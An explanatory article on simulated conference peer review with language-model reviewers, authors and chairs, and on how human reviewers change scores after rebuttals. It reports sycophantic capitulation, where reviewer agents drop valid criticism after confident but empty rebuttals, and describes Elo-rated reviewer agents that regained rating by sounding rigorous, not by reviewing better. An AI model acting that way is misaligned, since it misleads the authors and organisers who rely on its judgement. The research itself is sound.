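# Simulated peer review with language-model reviewers and author rebuttals

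## Conference review and the language models that imitate it

Simulated peer review uses language models to imitate how a scientific conference decides which papers to accept. A model writes reviews of a paper, answers them on the authors' behalf, discusses the paper with other copies of itself and recommends a decision. Researchers run these simulations to study how human reviewers behave, and builders of automated research systems run them to evaluate papers their systems have written. The rebuttal, which is the authors' written response to the initial reviews, is important in both cases. Reviewers read it before the final decision and may change their scores.

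The simulations copy computer-science conferences. A conference paper in computer science is often the final form of a piece of work, and *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) ranks the leading conferences at least on a par with leading journals. These conferences are also very large. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions, of which it accepted 27.4%, and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four per reviewer.

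### From submission to decision

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, another of the main venues, describes its review procedure in a handbook, NeurIPS (2026). Each reviewer first fills in a form with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, ideally three to five questions for the authors, and grades from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A 6 means a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact, a 4 is a borderline accept, a 3 is a borderline reject, and a 1 might go to a paper whose results are already well known. Reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The form encourages them to state what would raise or lower their score, which gives the authors something definite to answer.

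An area chair, the senior reviewer who leads the discussion of a paper, then reads the reviews. In most years the chair writes a summary, called the meta-review, only at the end. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a pilot of an early meta-review with a list of questions, so that authors know which objections matter before they reply. If the authors successfully answer every question on the list, the chair should be ready to accept the paper.

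Under the 2026 NeurIPS timetable, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to write the rebuttal. They may use up to 10,000 characters per review and may report new results, but they may not submit a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. ICLR's 2027 rules allow the paper to grow from nine pages to ten during the discussion to make room for new material. Comparisons of score changes across the two venues therefore need to account for the fact that ICLR reviewers may be judging a changed paper, not just a reply.

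For the next week, the authors, reviewers and area chair could all write to one another. The reviewers and chair then had another week without the authors. NeurIPS asks reviewers to keep an open mind, to revise their reviews when they get new information, and to explain any changes. It values agreement among reviewers but doesn't require it. ICML limits the exchange with authors to three messages of at most 5,000 characters each: the rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' follow-up.

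In the final meta-review, the area chair states whether the rebuttal dealt with the main objections. No formula turns scores into a decision. A chair may overrule reviewers who all agree, though NeurIPS then expects a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair checks that different chairs apply similar standards. A simulation can replace the chair's judgement with an explicit rule, such as a quota that accepts a fixed share of papers or a threshold that accepts every paper above a fixed score.

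Studies of this process often use two measurements, the score shift and the spread. The score shift is a reviewer's final score minus their initial score, so a move from 3 to 4 is a shift of +1. The spread is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores, and its meaning depends on whether it is calculated from the scores for a single paper or from all scores at a conference.

### One model in every role

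A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the context and repeats until the answer is complete.

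A developer can turn such a predictor into a conversational partner by starting the context with a prompt, a text that describes a situation and a character. The most likely continuation is then one that fits the character. If the prompt describes an experienced reviewer for a machine-learning conference and a paper follows, the continuation will be a review. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, so that it is polite and helpful by default.

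In artificial intelligence, an agent is software that observes its surroundings and acts on them in a closed loop. In a simulated review, those surroundings are mostly documents. A reviewer agent receives the paper and returns a review with a score, then receives the rebuttal and returns a revised score. An author agent reads the reviews and writes the rebuttal. A chair agent reads everything and recommends a decision. One model can play all these roles because each role is defined only in the model's context. In *AGENTREVIEW*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) create knowledgeable, irresponsible and malicious reviewers by changing the description in the prompt.

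Three reviewer agents built on one model have had the same training, so if one misses a flaw, the other two are likely to miss it as well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who learned the subject separately.

Chance also affects a reviewer agent's score. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show what a model does when it plays a part. A model asked to think of an object does not choose one at the start. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the answer regenerated, the model may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier replies. A reviewer agent's score is likewise sampled from several that the context allows, so the same agent might give the same paper a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. An experimenter who wants to attribute a score change to the rebuttal therefore needs repeated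 runs, preferably including some in which the agent scores the paper a second time without a rebuttal.

### Words for a change of score

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. For example, if an author writes that a theorem is correct and the reviewer must have misread it, a sycophantic reviewer agent apologises and agrees, although the proof still has a gap. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) explicitly exempts genuine agreement and politeness, and applies the label only where agreement replaces independent judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy more mathematically, as moving further towards the user's belief than Bayesian inference would justify. This description suits reviewing well because a good rebuttal should change a reviewer's assessment to some extent.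 For the same reason, counting how often a model agrees is not an adequate measure of sycophancy, a point that *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) makes about sycophancy in general.

A reviewer *capitulates* when it drops or softens a valid criticism although the author has given no good reason to. Capitulation is an event, whereas sycophancy is a disposition. For example, a reviewer agent might correctly object that a paper leaves out the strongest competing method. The author agent confidently replies that the comparison is unnecessary, without giving an argument, and the reviewer removes the objection from its revised review. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), confident rebuttals without new evidence raised an AI referee's average rating by 0.53 points.

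*Anchoring* is the opposite error, staying too close to one's first judgement after new information arrives. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 as insufficient adjustment from a starting value. Liu and colleagues tested for it in peer review. In their case, a figure in a paper appears to show an improvement of 0.02 on a five-point scale, and the reviewer gives a low score. The figure turns out to be a frozen animation, and the real improvement is about 0.4. An anchored reviewer raises the score, but not as high as if the figure had worked from the start. Without a comparison to reviewers who saw the working figure from the start, a small score change could equally mean that the rebuttal was weak. The 108 researchers in the experiment showed no significant anchoring.

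Capitulation pushes scores up too far and anchoring holds them back, so the average shift can look reasonable even when individual reviewers make both mistakes.

The remaining terms concern how reviewers influence each other. *Convergence* is the observed fall in the spread of scores after discussion, whatever its cause. If three reviewers start at 2, 3 and 5 and finish at 3, 3 and 4, their mean is still 3.33, but the standard deviation has fallen from 1.25 to 0.47. *Herding* is one possible cause. A reviewer herds by moving towards other reviewers' views because they hold them, not because of their arguments. The reviewer who gave a 5 is herding if they lower it to a 4 only because they saw two low scores, but not if they lower it because a colleague pointed out that the main result appeared in an earlier paper.

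In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) describe a trial at ICML 2020 that made the most positive reviewer more likely to open the discussion of some papers and the most negative reviewer more likely to open the discussion of others. Scores converged by nearly the same amount in both groups, but who opened the discussion made no significant difference to acceptance, and the trial found no evidence of herding. Convergence does not show that judgement has improved, either. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) on reviewers of medical care, in which discussion brought the two members of a pair closer together but left different pairs as far apart as before. If discussion had led each pair towards the right answer, the pairs should also have moved closer to each other.

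### Why researchers simulate review

Researchers simulate peer review partly because access to real reviews is limited, and a simulation has no real reviewers whom a leak could expose. NeurIPS publishes reviews and author discussions for accepted papers but keeps reviewers' names secret, and it makes this material public for a rejected paper only if the paper's authors choose to. Conferences have good reason to be cautious. Midway through the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of submissions. Reports followed of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, with reviewers under pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal and assigned new area chairs.

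Even with complete records, causes would be hard to separate. A strong paper is easier to defend, so its authors may write a better rebuttal, and a later rise in its score could come from the paper or from the rebuttal. Similarly, a reviewer who opens the discussion may be the most energetic person in the group, who would have dominated it anyway. Liu and colleagues ran their experiment outside a real conference because nobody can control paper quality and rebuttal strength inside one. With models, an experimenter can hold the paper and the initial reviews fixed, supply a sound rebuttal in one run and an empty one in another, and compare the final scores.

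Automated research systems provide a more practical reason to simulate peer review. Software that writes papers needs a way to tell better drafts from worse ones, and human reviewers are too slow and too few to read every version. In a review loop, a model reviews the paper, and the system revises it and submits it for review again.

These purposes call for different standards. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, similarly distinguish systems that divide up the work of reviewing to produce better reviews from systems that simulate the process to study it. A system for studying human review should resemble it. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines such simulations by their aim of producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. A system for producing verdicts should give sound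 papers high scores and flawed ones low scores, whether or not it resembles human review. A reviewer agent that was never swayed by an empty rebuttal would be an excellent judge, but a poor imitation of human reviewers if they are sometimes swayed.

Evidence that language models respond as people do is mixed. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss a comparison covering 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues accept simulation as a way to find hypotheses worth testing, but want human data and a statistical correction before anyone treats its results as confirmed. That seems the right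 standard for simulated review too, so an effect found only among reviewer agents should count as a hypothesis to test. Human review is also becoming harder to compare simulations against, because some reviewers use language models themselves. In Dudík's survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the responding reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use language models reported using one anyway.

The case for verdicts looks stronger, at least for first reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a reviewer that writes an excellent first report may still handle the author's rebuttal badly. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a counterargument more readily when a user presents it as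 a follow-up than when they compare both answers side by side.

Models also change their answers partly because they are uncertain. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions many times to see how settled their answers were, then suggested a wrong alternative. On business questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched to the wrong alternative in 13.9% of cases where its sampled answers had all agreed and in 29.9% where they had varied. A reviewer agent that raises its score after a rebuttal may therefore have found a real answer to its criticism, been unsure of the criticism from the start, or yielded to a confident tone. ICML asks its human reviewers to explain, after reading the rebuttal, whether it resolved their main concerns or changed their evaluation. A model can write this explanation too, but the explanation is generated text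 like the score, so deciding whether the model learned something or gave in requires evidence beyond its own explanation.

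## How a simulated review runs from submission to decision

AgentReview (Jin et al., 2024) puts a language model in every role of a conference review, and later simulations often cite it as a starting point. Its simulation begins once three reviewers have the paper, so it skips earlier steps such as bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they want to review. *CABAL* (2026) simulates bidding separately, to study collusion.

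### Papers, model and documents

Jin and colleagues used 523 submissions to ICLR from 2020 to 2023, partly because ICLR publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The sample has 350 rejected papers and 173 accepted ones (125 posters, 29 spotlights and 19 orals, in rising order of distinction). The agents received each paper's title, abstract, main text, and figure and table captions, but not the figures themselves, so the reviewer agents could not notice a misleading plot.

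According to the appendix, every agent ran on gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that current models have long surpassed. Jin and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini, but content filters suppressed criticism, the reviews were superficial and the scores were too generous. The general level of AgentReview's scores therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose the model.

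The experiments cost about $2,780 and produced over 53,800 documents by Jin and colleagues' count. They list 10,460 reviews and rebuttals, 23,535 discussion documents, 9,414 meta-reviews and 9,414 decisions, which add up to 52,823. There are 18 decisions per paper because the same papers went through the procedure under many different settings.

Many of these runs also share text, because Jin and colleagues reused the initial reviews and rebuttals from a baseline run where possible. To test the effect of one careless reviewer, for example, they generated a new review only for that reviewer and kept the existing reviews for the others. This saves money and removes some of the chance variation between runs, but an unusual baseline review reappears in every setting that reuses it. For most questions, the effective sample size is the number of papers (523), not the number of documents the agents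 wrote.

### The five phases

In the first phase, three reviewer agents read the paper and review it without seeing each other's reviews. Each writes about the paper's significance and novelty, reasons to accept it, reasons to reject it and suggestions for improvement, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The reviews average 438 words.

Jin and colleagues also run a public demo where users can upload their own papers, and its prompts are more detailed than those in the article. A score of 10 is for the top 2% of papers and an 8 for the top 10%. A 6 is for a paper that supports its major claims but could be rejected without great loss to the conference, and a 5 is for one with major technical problems. Reviewers are also told not to give scores of 7 or higher before the rebuttal, unless the paper is exceptionally original and significantly advances the field. If the experiments used this instruction,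 most initial scores were capped at 6 until the author replied, and some could then have risen only because the cap was lifted.

The demo's definition of a 5 also states that the reviewer leans towards rejection but "can be persuaded if my co-reviewers think otherwise". It doesn't require the co-reviewers to have good arguments. The average initial score in the baseline run was 5.05, so if the experiments used this scale, a typical reviewer agent gave a score defined partly by willingness to go along with co-reviewers.

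In the second phase, the author agent reads the reviews and writes a separate rebuttal to each, averaging 371 words. It should clear up misunderstandings, justify the paper's methods and acknowledge valid criticism. In the demo, the agent is prompted to write a brief response that covers every question and weakness and leaves out the praise.

The chair agent then opens a discussion among the reviewers and asks them to reconsider their scores in light of the rebuttals. Each reviewer agent writes an updated review and gives a final score. The updated reviews average 190 words, less than half the length of the originals.

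In the fourth phase, the chair agent writes a meta-review of about 257 words that combines the reviews, rebuttals, discussion and scores with its own view of the paper. The demo's chair also gives a score and is prompted to assume that the authors have already made the revisions they promised.

Finally, the chair agent reads its meta-reviews for a batch of ten papers and accepts three or four, following a 32% quota set to match ICLR's average acceptance rate for those years. Each paper therefore competes with the nine others in its batch, and a rise in its scores helps only if the others' scores rise less. Criticisms reach this phase mainly through the meta-review, so an objection that the chair left out is unlikely to affect the decision.

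Jin and colleagues print one case in full, the simulated review of *Image as Set of Points*, a real paper that appeared at ICLR. The paper treats an image as an unordered collection of points and extracts features by clustering them. A reviewer agent gave it a 5, praising the new approach but asking for tests on more datasets, a fuller study of the method's components and a comparison of computing requirements. The author agent promised nearly all of this. The chair agent also gave the paper a 5 and wrote in the meta-review that the reviewers had kept their scores because no updated manuscript existed.

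This meta-review mentions missing revisions, although the demo prompt instructs the chair not to. Either the chair in the experiments had a different prompt, or it ignored the instruction. The demo prompts are therefore useful evidence of how AgentReview can work, but the agents in the published experiments may have read different ones.

### Reviewer types and chair styles

The baseline reviewers have no particular character. In other settings, Jin and colleagues add a short description to the prompt of one reviewer, and in some experiments of two or all three. The descriptions vary one of three traits:

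- *Commitment.* A responsible reviewer reads thoroughly and takes an active part in the discussion. An irresponsible one writes hasty, superficial reviews and does not like to discuss.
- *Intention.* A benign reviewer wants to help the authors improve their work, while still criticising technical flaws. A malicious one is harsh, dwells on faults and often aims at rejection.
- *Knowledge.* A knowledgeable reviewer has a PhD in the paper's subject. An unknowledgeable one lacks a strong background in it.

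The chair agent can have one of three styles. An authoritarian chair reads the paper itself and mostly ignores the reviewers, a conformist chair mostly follows them, and an inclusive chair combines their opinions with its own. In other settings, Jin and colleagues told one, two or all three reviewers that some papers had famous authors. They also ran the procedure without numerical scores.

These prompts partly determine the result, because a malicious reviewer agent that gives low scores is following its instructions. The other two reviewers' scores are more informative because nobody told them to be harsh.

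The same problem affects a finding about effort. With one irresponsible reviewer on the panel, the average length of the updated reviews fell from 195.5 to 159.0 words, and Jin and colleagues conclude that one careless reviewer lowers the commitment of the whole group. But the average would have fallen just as far if the two normal reviewers had written as much as before and the irresponsible one had written 86 words. That would be unsurprising, since its prompt told it to be hasty and to dislike discussion. We therefore can't tell from the average whether the whole group wrote less or only the irresponsible reviewer did.

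### What AgentReview leaves out

In AgentReview, the author agent gets one reply to each review, whereas NeurIPS authors and reviewers can write back and forth for a week. AgentReview is therefore not an exact replica of the review process, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes it.

A more serious limit is that the author agent cannot run experiments. Human authors often answer a request for another comparison by running it and reporting the results. The author agent can only explain, argue or promise, as it did for *Image as Set of Points*. If a reviewer agent doesn't change its assessment after such a rebuttal, it may be anchored to its first judgment, but the reason may also be that the rebuttal contains no new evidence. Jin and colleagues favor anchoring as an explanation for why rebuttals have little effect on decisions, though they also suggest that all the papers may improve together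 and keep their ranking.

The discussion phase also makes score shifts hard to interpret. Between their initial and final scores, reviewer agents receive the rebuttals, a request from the chair to reconsider, and the chance to respond to each other, and any of these could change a score. Jin and colleagues ran a setting without rebuttals, but they also removed the reviewers' discussion, so the comparison measures the joint effect of both phases. To isolate the rebuttal's effect, they would have needed to remove only the author's text and keep the discussion and the chair's request.

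Jin and colleagues did not compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones, although ICLR had published a decision for every paper. They argue that human reviewers vary too much in commitment, intention and knowledge for a direct comparison to be meaningful. A comparison would still have shown whether the baseline agents separate accepted papers from rejected ones better than chance, even though a second human committee would also have decided some of these papers differently. Readers could have used that result to decide how much weight to give the others.

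They did compare the content of the reviews, using software to match the main comments of the human and simulated reviews for 100 papers. At least two of the agents' four points matched a human comment for 90% of the papers, at least three for 77% and all four for 39%. Generic criticism probably makes such matches easier. The human reviewer of *Image as Set of Points* asked whether the method's good results were really due to the step that divides the image into regions, and proposed an experiment without that step. The reviewer agent raised the same step but asked only for a clearer explanation, which gives the author nothing decisive to test.

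### Designs that change one part

Three later systems keep the panel of reviewer agents but change other parts of the simulation. Generative Agent Reviewers, from Bougie and Watanabe's *Generative Reviewer Agents* (2025), gives reviewers a memory and personas inferred from past reviews, and has no simulated author. An earlier version appeared as *Generative Adversarial Reviews* (2024). ReViewGraph, from Li, Fan and colleagues' *Automatic Paper Reviewing with Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning over LLM-Simulated Reviewer-Author Debates* (2025), keeps the author but replaces the chair's judgement with a trained network. Huang, Lu and colleagues' *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) drops the author and gives each reviewer a reputation that carries over from paper to paper.

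| Simulation | What reviewers see at first | What they see before their final review | Does an author reply? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReview (Jin and colleagues) | The paper's text | The rebuttals and the reviewers' discussion | Yes, once to each review | A chair agent that accepts 3 or 4 papers in 10 |
| Generative Agent Reviewers (Bougie and Watanabe) | A structured summary of the paper and an assessment of its novelty | Their own drafts and human reviews of similar work | No | A chair agent or a score threshold |
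| ReViewGraph (Li and colleagues) | The full paper, including its images | The author's point-by-point rebuttal | Yes | A network trained on real decisions |
| Elo-ranked simulation (Huang and colleagues) | The paper | The other reviewers' reviews | No | A chair agent, which in some runs sees the reviewers' ratings |

#### Generative Agent Reviewers

Bougie and Watanabe's system first converts the paper into a graph. A model extracts ideas, claims, technical details and evidence, and links them with relations such as "supports". It merges claims that the paper repeats in different words. An algorithm divides the graph into clusters of related items, and the reviewers read a description of each cluster instead of the whole paper. They also receive a novelty score from 1 to 4, which a model assigns after searching for similar earlier work.

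To make a persona, the system has to judge how strict a real reviewer is, and blind review makes this difficult. Reviewers are anonymous, so each of them is known only from a single review, and a harsh review may just mean that the paper was bad. Bougie and Watanabe have a model compare reviewer $r$'s review with $N$ randomly chosen reviews of other papers, and calculate

$$s_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model judges } r \text{ stricter than } r_i].$$

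The score $s_r$ is the share of comparisons in which $r$ looks stricter. The model also receives other reviews of the same paper, which help it distinguish a strict reviewer from a weak paper. Similar comparisons determine most of the other traits, such as tone and open-mindedness.

The memory contains descriptions of parts of earlier papers and human reviewers' comments on them. A reviewer agent drafts a review and then goes through the paper's clusters in several rounds. For each cluster, it retrieves the most similar earlier ones with their human comments, then adds or corrects points in its draft. Three to six agents do this without seeing each other's work. An agent's scores can change between drafts, but not in response to an author or another reviewer.

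Unlike Jin and colleagues, Bougie and Watanabe tested their system against real decisions, on 1,000 papers from each of three conferences. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the system classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. For ICLR 2023, the version with a score threshold reached 0.70. Either using random personas or removing the memory lowered this to 0.64. The human comparison figure, 0.66, comes from a NeurIPS 2021 experiment on different papers.

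The chair agent did slightly worse than the threshold, at 0.66. With GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the chair did better than the threshold, 0.74 to 0.72, so the better decision rule seems to depend on the model.

Some of this accuracy may come from leaked information. Bougie and Watanabe remove a paper's own reviews from the memory only if the title matches exactly, so a renamed paper's reviews can remain, and some of the test papers may have been in the models' training data. Personas taken from real reviewers may also contain some information about the verdict if the system infers them from reviews of the paper being judged. Separately, the novelty scores were too high for unoriginal papers and too low for very original ones. An author's reply might correct such an error, but this design doesn't include one.

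#### ReViewGraph

Li and colleagues use three reviewer agents, an author agent and a senior reviewer agent that directs the exchange. The reviewers name strengths before weaknesses, the author answers point by point, and the senior reviewer asks the reviewers to revise or reaffirm their views. A model then turns the dialogue into a graph whose nodes are the paper's title, individual opinions and four criteria: novelty of method, completeness of experiments, clarity of motivation and quality of writing. Links between reviewers' opinions have labels such as "agree", "disagree" and "complement", while links between a reviewer and the author show how the author responded, for example by accepting, rejecting or clarifying a criticism.

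A neural network learns to predict the real decision from this graph. It updates each node using the nodes linked to it, with separate weights for different kinds of link. It then averages the nodes of each type and calculates whether acceptance or rejection is more likely. Li and colleagues trained it separately on ICLR papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. On unseen papers from the same years, it was right 70.3%, 66.1% and 71.7% of the time. Accepting every paper would have been right 56%, 58% and 53% of the time.

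Removing the links between reviewers and author barely changed the network's accuracy. It fell to 69.6% in 2023, 65.8% in 2024 and 70.4% in 2025, or two more errors among 276 papers, one among 292 and five among 388. Removing the title lowered accuracy more in every year. Differences of one or two papers are too small to show that the parts matter, though Li and colleagues treat both drops as evidence that they do. The test doesn't show that the rebuttal was useless, because the author's opinions stayed in the graph and the reviewers had already read the rebuttal when they revised their comments.

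#### The Elo-ranked simulation

Huang and colleagues left out the author because they wanted to study how reviewers affect each other, and because Jin and colleagues had found that rebuttals matter little in simulated review. The second reason is weak, because AgentReview's author agent could not supply new results. Still, leaving out the author has an advantage over AgentReview's mixed discussion phase, because when a reviewer changes its mind between the first and second review, the cause can only be the other reviews or chance.

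The simulation has six reviewer characters, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash: an expert, a critic, a bluffer who reads only part of the paper but sounds confident, an optimist, a harmonizer who seeks consensus, and a skimmer. A random group of three reviews each paper. The chair agent makes the decision and rates the quality of the three reviews. Each reviewer starts with an Elo rating of 1,500. The best of the three gains 100 points, the worst loses 100, and the middle one's rating stays the same. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, the size of a change also depends on the opponent's rating, but Huang and colleagues use fixed amounts.

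Huang and colleagues ran 30 rounds of two papers under each of three conditions. The chair's decisions agreed with the real ones in 55% of cases when nobody saw the ratings, 67% when only the chair saw them, and 70% when the reviewers saw them too and could write themselves notes on how to improve. With 60 decisions per condition, the first increase amounts to about seven papers, which is suggestive, and the second to about two, which could easily be chance. They had excluded papers on which human reviewers disagreed strongly, which probably made the task easier.

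Once the reviewers could see their ratings, the critic and the bluffer recovered some of the points they had lost, mostly by adjusting their tone, selectivity and confidence rather than by consistently writing better reviews. The share of good papers that the chair accepted also fell from 86% to 64%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the reviewers learned to sound rigorous because the chair rewarded it.

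## How human reviewers change their scores after a rebuttal

Most human reviewers keep their first score after a rebuttal. Those who change it usually move one step on the scale, and whether they move up or down depends a good deal on the conference. Studying these changes requires the scores from before and after the rebuttal, and few conferences preserve both. OpenReview, which hosts ICLR's reviews, overwrites a reviewer's old score with the new one, so researchers have to copy the scores as soon as the reviews come out and again after the rebuttal period.

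### The 2018 record

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) kept reviewers' scores from before and after the rebuttal for its 2018 meeting. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores for 3,870 reviews, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers raised 245 scores, lowered 248 and left 3,377 unchanged, and the average stayed at 3.17. Before the rebuttal, the scores that were later raised averaged 2.65, and those later lowered averaged 4.17.

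Gao and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. Its inputs were the reviewers' scores and properties of the author's response, such as length, specificity and politeness. They measured its performance with macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most common one. Always predicting "keep" gave a macro-F1 of 0.301. The model reached 0.336 using only the response properties, 0.526 using only the scores, and 0.540 using both.

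The best predictor of how a reviewer's score changed after the rebuttal was the gap between their first score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who started far from that average tended to move toward it. The rebuttal mattered somewhat more for borderline papers, where specific and convincing replies were associated with higher scores.

Gao and colleagues called the pull towards other reviewers' scores "peer pressure". They later accepted, in a clarification titled *Additional Notes*, that the term could mislead. The data can't separate herding from persuasion by other reviewers' arguments. Area chairs also ask for consensus when scores are far apart.

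### ICLR from 2022 to 2025

ICLR's record is much larger. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 2022 conference, and *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covers 2024 and 2025. ICLR reset its 2026 scores after reviewers' identities leaked, so that year's final scores can't show how reviewers responded to rebuttals.

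| Conference | Reviews | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 (Gao and colleagues) | 3,870 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 87.3% |
| ICLR 2022 (Huang, Huang and colleagues) | 12,863 | 18.0% | 1.4% | 80.6% |
| ICLR 2024 (Kargaran and colleagues) | 26,878 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| ICLR 2025 (Kargaran and colleagues) | 46,353 | 23.1% | 1.4% | 75.5% |

At ACL, changed scores fell as often as they rose, while at ICLR more than nine in ten changes were increases. Huang, Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR reviewers are more generous because their reviews become public. Another likely reason is that ICLR authors can revise the paper during the discussion, which ACL authors could not. A simulation in which the author only writes a reply is closer to ACL's procedure, so its builders shouldn't assume that it should reproduce ICLR's mostly upward changes.

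In 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers chose from the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with 5 just below the line for acceptance and 6 just above it. Reviewers who raised their scores did so by about 1.7 points on average in both years. The most common moves were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, each to the next available score. Most reviewers didn't change their scores, so the average over all reviews rose by only 0.28 points in 2024 and 0.37 in 2025. In 71% of the 2025 reviews where the overall score changed, the reviewer left the other grades, such as soundness and contribution, unchanged.

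In 2025, only about half of reviewers wrote to the authors after the initial review. Kargaran and colleagues' figures imply that about 40% of those who wrote raised their scores, compared with about 6% of those who stayed silent. For 2024, the shares are about 35% and 6%. Part of the gap must come from reviewers who wrote only to announce a higher score, so the gap doesn't show that discussion raises scores. It still matters for simulations, because a reviewer agent always reads the rebuttal and answers. The agent is therefore most like the human reviewers who wrote back, and they raised their scores about twice as often as reviewers in general.

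### Which replies go with a rise

To find out which replies go with higher scores, Kargaran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the replies to reviews of 4,000 papers. They then trained a logistic regression on these labels and on the scores. It gives every feature $x$ one weight for each outcome, and the weights are related to the odds of a rise by

$$\frac{P(\text{rise})}{P(\text{no change})} \propto e^{(w_{\text{rise}} - w_{\text{no change}})\,x},$$

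where $x$ counts standard deviations above the feature's average. For the reviewer's own first score, the weights are −1.01 and 0.08. A first score one standard deviation higher therefore multiplies the odds of a rise by $e^{-1.09}$, or about 0.34, if everything else stays the same. The same increase in the other reviewers' average multiplies the odds by about 1.7.

Replies that backed a clarification with evidence were associated with more score increases (by a factor of about 1.5), and vague, generic defences with fewer (about 0.6). But agreement or disagreement without reasons was also associated with more increases (about 1.4). Some reviewers may have given in to an unsupported reply, or authors may have agreed with small criticisms that needed no argument. The weights for kinds of reply varied considerably between training runs, while those for the scores were stable. The exact factors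 are therefore less reliable than the finding that scores were stronger predictors than replies.

Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, found that the initial review gives some indication of how the reviewer's score will change. They studied 73,000 pairs of reviewer scores from before and after the rebuttal at the same two ICLR conferences. Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 read each initial review with the scores removed and estimated which score the text implied. When the text implied a higher score than the reviewer had given, such as a 6 for a paper scored 5, 31.9% of scores later rose, compared with 8.3% when it implied a lower score.

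Louis and colleagues also measured how much the exchange with the author adds to such predictions. They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model ranks a random review whose score rose as more likely to rise than a random review whose score didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For 6,705 reviews that drew a real exchange, information from the initial reviews gave an AUC of 0.747, and adding the exchange raised it to 0.804.

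In the 2022 data, Huang, Huang and colleagues found almost no gain, from 0.770 with the reviewers' scores to 0.774 with everything they measured. Their measures of the reply were cruder, including word counts, politeness and the overlap between reply and review, so the larger gain is probably the better estimate of what the exchange adds. It may still overstate what the author adds, because the exchange also includes the reviewer's messages, and a reviewer who writes that the main concern is resolved has nearly stated the new score.

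Louis and colleagues tested 44 features of the exchanges, and 23 still predicted score changes with a different model and in a year of data they had held back. Most of those 23 were ways for a rebuttal to fail. This fits the result for vague defences and suggests that a bad rebuttal is easier to recognise than a good one.

### A higher rate at EMNLP 2025

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, July 2026) reports more frequent changes at the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The reviews come from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share and that keeps both versions of every score. The overall score changed in 29.7% of 3,006 reviews, by half a point in 24.2% and by more in 5.5%. Lu doesn't separate rises from falls. The sample has only about 1.5 reviews per paper. It probably leans towards accepted papers, because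 the study compares first drafts with final published versions, so the rate for all submissions could well be lower.

About two thirds of the half-point changes crossed a boundary that matters for the decision, between 2.5 and 3 or between 3 and 3.5. Many changes would probably have fallen near these boundaries anyway, because about 71% of all first scores were within half a point of the most common score. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers are more likely to change a score when it could affect the decision.

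Lu also shows that confusing initial scores with final ones can change which model appears more accurate. Four language models read initial reviews and predicted the reviewer's score. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models was the most accurate against the initial scores, coming within half a point 79% of the time, but it was less accurate than the smaller one against the final scores. Testing a reviewer agent's first scores on public ICLR data risks the same mistake, because the website shows the final scores.

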